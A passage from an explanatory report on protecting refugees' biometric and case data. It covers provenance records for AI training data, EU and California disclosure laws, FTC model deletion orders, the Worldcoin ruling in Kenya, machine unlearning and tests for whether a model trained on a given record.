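None of these designs hides all the data. The food card system hides names, but the station still has a count of the households that came each day. Like WFP's totals, those counts could expose a group's movements or help train a planning model. Names and interview notes from registration need separate protection, because someone could still paste them into a chatbot.

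### Fraud, audits, governments and suppliers

Fraud is harder to prevent when there are several food stations, because a household could collect at one and then go to another unless the stations share their lists of used tags. Wang and colleagues suggest sending the lists over the internet or carrying them on a USB stick. Where neither is possible, each household can use a fixed station, but this would be harder for families who have to move.

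Donors want proof that their food reached real recipients, and the card system can provide some of it without names. For each collection, the card seals the amount in a mathematical commitment:

c = g^m × h^r

Here m is the number of bags, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying the commitments adds the amounts inside them. If three households collect 5, 3 and 4 bags, the station can prove that the total is 12 without showing the auditor what each household received. The auditor also checks the signatures and compares the total with the warehouse's records.

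This would catch a station that invented collections, but not a registration office that invented households. An auditor might want to visit some of the families to check that they exist, and would need their names and addresses. The agency could let auditors see a small random sample under supervision instead of giving them the full list.

Host governments are a harder problem. An agency that has no fingerprint database cannot hand one over, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise to refuse. But a government can insist on a copy as a condition of letting the agency work, or take over registration itself, as Kenya did. Wang and colleagues cite a dispute in Yemen between WFP and the Houthi authorities over the use and control of biometric data. Cryptography cannot settle such a dispute. A soldier at a checkpoint could also learn that someone receives aid by finding the card.

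The ICRC's policy allows an exception when another organisation can no longer operate. The ICRC may temporarily take over that organisation's biometric system so that people don't lose their aid. It then has up to six months to assess the risks and recommend how to bring the system into line with its rules. This is sensible in an emergency, but it could leave the ICRC with a central database that it would not have built itself.

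Card-held biometrics can also make it harder to change suppliers. An agency with a central archive of images can ask a new company to produce new templates from them. Without the archive, it may have to scan everyone again if only one company's software can read the old templates. Agencies can reduce this risk by requiring an open template format from the start. Published code also helps, and both Wang and colleagues and Rausch and colleagues have released theirs. Scanning everyone again would be expensive, but keeping millions of images in case the agency changes supplier would bring back the risk that the cards were meant to remove.

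## Provenance records and deletion orders for AI training data

A company can't train on a fingerprint if the only copy is on a card. But agencies will keep storing photographs, case notes and other records centrally, and some of these will pass to suppliers, researchers and governments. Each new holder needs a record of the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, what it was meant for, what permission covers it and who has held it. Regulators need this record too, because they can order a company to destroy a model only if someone knows what the company trained it on.

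### What the record should contain

Amina, a hypothetical refugee, fled Sudan and registered with an aid agency at a camp in eastern Chad. A provenance record for her photograph would need seven entries.

| Entry | For Amina's photograph |
|---|---|
| Collector | The agency's registration desk, eastern Chad, 4 March 2023 |
| Original purpose | A ration card and a check for duplicate registrations |
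| Legal basis | The agency's mandate, although she also signed a consent form |
| Whether she could refuse | Not in practice, because people without a photograph waited three weeks for food |
| Permitted uses | The card, duplicate checks and food collection, but not product development |
| Expiry | Two years after she last collects food |
| Transfers | The date, recipient, purpose and conditions of each one |

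The entry on refusal matters most for people under humanitarian duress. It should state how many people refused and what happened to them, not just whether people consented. In Bangladesh, UNHCR's system printed a "yes" on the receipt of a Rohingya man who said nobody had asked him. If a "yes" like that is passed on with the data, a company three transfers later will take it as valid consent. If the entry shows that none of 40,000 people refused, a buyer should suspect that they were unable to refuse.

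*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable chain for AI agents, with a minimum set of fields at each stage and one entry for every handoff. Aid data needs the same kind of record for its transfers, because a single description written at the start cannot cover recipients nobody had thought of yet.

A detailed provenance record could itself put people in danger. An entry such as "Masalit families, eastern Chad, March 2023" could help an armed group looking for Masalit families. The agency should therefore share the full record only with auditors, and give recipients only the conditions they must follow.

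### From a ration card to a model

Amina's photograph could reach a commercial product through a series of steps that each look fairly reasonable.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the trail |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The agency stores the photograph with her case number | Complete |
| June 2023 | A software company starts hosting the database | Complete, if the agency logs the transfer |
| January 2024 | The agency removes names and case numbers from 40,000 photographs for a university study of ageing faces | De-identification breaks the link to Amina |
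| September 2024 | The university merges them with 360,000 other photographs and writes one description for the whole set | Merging hides the camp's conditions |
| March 2025 | A company trains a face recognition model on all 400,000 | Conversion into parameters ends the trail for individual pictures |
| November 2025 | The company uses this model to train a smaller one on computer-generated faces | The new training set contains no photographs of real people |

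If Amina asks in February 2024 for her photograph back, the university will no longer be able to tell from the labels which of the 40,000 is hers. It could find hers by searching the set with a new picture of her. A secret key linking photographs to case numbers would be simpler but, as with the helpline's transcripts, a thief could use it too.

After the merger, the description might read "400,000 faces, 31 countries, for research". The ban on product development is easy to leave out because it applied to only a tenth of the pictures. The university should either apply the strictest conditions to the whole set or keep the parts separate. Once the company trains a model on the set, each picture's effect mixes with those of the others, so no number in the model comes from Amina's picture alone.

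Aggregating records into totals also breaks the trail. Suppose the agency also gives a planning company the number of households that collect food each week, and Amina's is one of 212. The company cannot tell which household is hers, so it cannot remove her. The agency could send a corrected total, but changes in totals can expose a family, as with WFP's headcounts.

A batch number could preserve much of a photograph's provenance. The agency would give the same number to everyone registered at the camp in a given month and keep it on the photographs when it removes the names. The university would list every batch with its conditions, and the company would log which batches it used for each model, including models trained on another model's output. An auditor could then find every model trained directly or indirectly on Amina's batch, though nobody could calculate what her picture contributed.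 The batches have to be large, because a number shared by only twelve people might identify them.

### What developers must document now

The closest existing standard is *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It covers who created a dataset and why, whether people consented and could withdraw, how long the data may be kept and what it should not be used for. It does not ask what people would have lost by refusing, and it describes a dataset at one moment without tracking it as it passes between holders. It is also voluntary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a short document describing the model.

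The law is starting to require some of this information. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in biometrics, asylum and border control. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers' data governance to cover the origin of their training and testing data and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection". The developer of a high-risk system trained on Amina's photograph would have to establish that the agency took it for a ration card. Article 10 does not require the developer to publish its findings, or the new use to be compatible with the old one, which remains a matter for the GDPR.

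It is also not yet in force, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a face recognition system to private customers before the deadline, and does not significantly change its design afterwards, may never have to investigate where the faces came from.

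### The EU's training-data summaries

Another part of the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026.

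The amount of detail depends on how the developer got the data:

- A developer must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images.
- For data under a commercial licence from its owner, the developer only has to tick "yes" and say whether it is text, images or something else.
- Other private datasets need names only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description will do, including whether they contain personal data.
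- For users' chats, the developer must say whether it trained on them.
- Data that customers supply to adapt a model for their own purposes is left out.

These rules protect trade secrets and make sense for copyright, since an owner who has signed a licence already knows about it. But they work badly for people whose data someone else licensed. If a helpline sold its archive to the developer of a general-purpose model, the summary's only record of the sale might be a tick and the word "text".

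In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries labelled as such, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for an image model by Bria AI got 87% for transparency. Bria said it had used only licensed data, so it had little to disclose. A model trained entirely on a helpline's licensed conversations could presumably score just as well.

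Compliance has improved since. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in August, including some from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The average grade was around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, did not say which version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. The grades are harsher than a legal test would be, because the scoring method treats optional fields as mandatory. But leaving out the websites is still a serious omission, since the template requires a list of the main ones.

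### California's law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The requirement covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The documentation must include who owns the datasets and how the developer acquired them, according to a Tech Policy Press summary. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that developers must state when the data was collected, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information.

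For licensed data, this is more useful than the EU's tick box because it identifies the owner. But the law uses the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy act, which protects residents of the state. A developer could therefore argue that case notes about a refugee in Jordan are not "personal information" and leave them out of that answer. The table compares these rules with the entries in Amina's record.

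| Entry | *Datasheets for Datasets* | Article 10 | EU training summary | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Yes | Yes, as the origin | Only for some datasets | Source or owner |
| Original purpose | Yes | Yes, for personal data | No | No |
| Legal basis | Consent | No | No | Licence or purchase |
| Whether people could refuse | No | No | No | No |
| Permitted uses | Yes | No | No | No |
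| Expiry | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every transfer | No | Partly, as the origin | No | No |

### When a model comes from unlawful data

Besides requiring documentation, the GDPR allows regulators to order deletion. It applies to companies established in the EU even when the people in the data live elsewhere, so it could protect Amina in Chad if the company that trained on her face were, say, French. According to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, regulators can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as this is proportionate.

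The legal effect of unlawful training depends heavily on whether the finished model still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If the model is not anonymous and its developer keeps using it, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too. Another company that takes over the model has to check where the data came from, including whether it came from a breach. A company that bought a model trained on the stolen records of aid recipients in Gaza would have trouble showing that it had checked properly.

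If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This could be a problem for Amina, because a face recognition model produces similarity scores rather than photographs, and its owner could argue that nobody can extract her face from it. The EDPB warns that asserting anonymity is not enough. Regulators can still act against the original training, so the owner might have to delete the model even after winning the argument about anonymity.

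### Which cases these laws would reach

| Case | Article 10, once it applies | EU training summary | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees' irises, if a supplier trained on them | If the system is high-risk and sold in the EU | No | If the supplier is established in the EU | No |
| US immigration photographs in NIST's tests | Unclear, because the companies never hold them | No | Probably not | No |
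| Helpline conversations at Loris | Probably not | Only for a general-purpose model | Probably not | Yes, for newer generative versions |
| WFP's data, if Palantir trained on it | Only for a high-risk system | Only for a general-purpose model | Not for true totals | Only for generative AI |
| Refugees' records that Mobile Fortify can search | No | No | No | No |
| Case notes in a personal chatbot account | Probably not | Yes, but only whether chats were used | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in general terms |

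The disclosure laws do the least for refugees' biometrics, the most sensitive data in the table, because those laws focus on chatbots and image generators. Rules about training data also wouldn't cover Mobile Fortify's search gallery, even if they applied to the US government.

The AI Act excludes international organisations, such as UN agencies, only when they use AI under certain agreements on police and judicial cooperation, according to Article 2 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Distributing food would not qualify for this exclusion, but the World Food Programme (WFP) would still have the UN's general immunity, so regulators would do better to start with its suppliers.

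The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The GDPR has a similar exclusion, but it covers only purely governmental processing, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. If a company first collected the data, the GDPR may still apply. California's law also has national security exceptions, according to ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency*.

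Nonprofit status mostly puts US charities outside the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that has most often made companies destroy their models. The GDPR applies to charities in Europe just as it does to companies.

### Model deletion orders

In 2019, the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete algorithms as well as data. The remedy has developed through three later cases.

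Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. According to the FTC, it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photographs, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition, some of which it sold to business customers. In a settlement that became final in 2021, it agreed to delete the models it had developed with users' pictures and to confirm this under oath. Crisis Text Line's deletion request to Loris mentioned only data, not models.

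In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that children as young as eight could use. The FTC said the company had collected children's data without proper parental permission and kept it indefinitely. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. From then on, it had to delete each child's data within a year of the child's last use of the app. This settlement comes closest to what Amina needs, because it combines a model deletion order with a retention limit and protects people whom the law regards as unable to consent for themselves.

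The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. A 2023 settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also requires the company to delete the photographs and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The main problem was the many poor-quality pictures that the system searched for matches, so deletion orders are not limited to training data.

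These orders are effective because they make a company delete the model as well as the data, and the model is most of what the company wanted. But all three were settlements, and the FTC needed deception, a breach of children's privacy law or unfair treatment of consumers as grounds. Everalbum also knew which models it had built from users' photographs. If Amina's photograph had reached a company through a university's merged dataset, the company might not know that it had a model to delete.

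### Payment for irises in Kenya

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, was co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and prove that each user is a different human being. When the project launched in July 2023, Kenyans queued to be scanned in return for cryptocurrency worth about $50. Kenya's government suspended the project within days.

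The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, challenged the collection in court. In May 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that the collection was unlawful because it lacked an adequate data protection impact assessment and because payment had undermined people's consent. The court ordered the companies to delete the biometric data within seven days, under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner.

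People in Nairobi who sold iris scans did not know what they were selling. The scan took only seconds to give but recorded an iris that lasts a lifetime, and without an impact assessment neither the sellers nor the regulator had a proper account of the risks. The objection that the ruling takes income from poor people and treats them as incapable of making a bargain, when they sell their labour every day, is therefore unpersuasive. People in Nairobi could also refuse and be no worse off, whereas Amina would have gone without food, so if $50 is enough to invalidate consent, consent given for a ration card is even weaker.

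World is also one of the few cases in which the company itself said it was training on the scans. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the project had scanned people in several countries, including Kenya, in trials before its launch. The company said it would delete the biometric data from these trials once its algorithms were "fully-trained". By then the models would already have been trained on the scans, so the company would no longer have needed them. The High Court's deletion order covered biometric data but not models.

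### Making a model forget

The certain way to remove someone's data from a model is to train a new one without it, which is slow and expensive for a large model. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that people can give consent in a moment but cannot withdraw it in the same way once their data has shaped a model. It adds that companies that adapt someone else's model often have no access to the original training data, so they cannot go back to the people whose data it contains.

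Machine unlearning is an attempt to do this more cheaply. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that has to be in place before training starts:

1. The developer divides the data into S parts and puts each person's data in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. When the system is in use, the models vote on the answer.
4. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained that person's data.

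With 20 parts, one withdrawal costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. The saving disappears quickly when many people withdraw. If k people in random parts withdraw together, the expected share of parts that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With the data split into 20 parts (S = 20), ten withdrawals affect about 40% of the parts, or eight models. A hundred withdrawals affect more than 99%, so the developer might as well retrain every model.

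People in an aid programme may well withdraw in bulk, for example after a court ruling or when an agency's permission expires, so the developer should keep their data in a separate part of the training data. If Amina's whole camp withdraws, the developer can delete the model trained on that part and combine the votes of the other 19 models without retraining any of them.

The disadvantage is that the other 19 models may not have been trained on any faces from the camp, so they could outvote the only model that recognises people from there well. Removing that model might make the system even worse for them. Biega and Finck report a similar problem with using less data in general, which may hardly change overall accuracy but harm some groups more than others. It would be better to use faces from paid volunteers in the same communities and spread them across all the parts.

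Modern language models are usually single models, not sets of models that vote. Researchers have tried to adjust these models after training so that they behave as if they had never seen certain data. Maini and colleagues tested this in *TOFU* (2024) by teaching a model facts about 200 invented authors and then trying to make it forget some of those authors. None of the methods they tested made the model behave like one that had never learned about them.

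*MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) compared eight methods for making a trained model forget data, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most could stop a model from reciting the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leaks. Unusually poor performance on a text can reveal that the model was made to forget it. The methods also damaged the model's general abilities and handled repeated deletion requests poorly. An agency with thousands of clients would inevitably make such repeated requests.

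Unlearned material can also come back. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that after certain kinds of unlearning, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid much of the change. A regulator who accepts unlearning instead of deletion should therefore test every version of the model that the company uses, including compressed ones.

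### Detecting whether a model used a record

If a company keeps no provenance records, an outsider can try to work out from the model whether it was trained on a particular document. The usual approach, membership inference, relies on models predicting text slightly better if it was in their training data. The difference is often tiny, because a large model may be trained on each document only once, among billions of others. Duan and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on language models whose training data is public, and in most settings the methods did barely better than guessing.

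Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a test that takes much more computation because it involves training many comparison models. It found a signal, but given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the test would identify the training document less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is far too low to prove that a company trained on Amina's case notes.

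Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that most tests for whether a model was trained on a document cannot serve as proof, because nobody knows how often they give a positive result for a model that was not. An agency can solve this by planting a randomly chosen marker in its data before sharing it. Suppose the agency writes 1,000 invented case notes in the same style, picks one at random to add to the files a supplier will receive, and keeps the rest secret. If the supplier's next model was not trained on the planted note, the chance that it would predict that note better than all the other 999 is one in 1,000. With five separate markers, the chance that every one would rank in the top tenth of its own set is one in 100,000.

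The agency would have to keep the invented people out of its real caseload, so that nobody sends them food or counts them as refugees. It would also need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and the model might not have memorized a note that appeared only once in its training data. A negative result would therefore not clear the supplier. But planting markers takes little work, and the agency needs the supplier's cooperation only to run the test.
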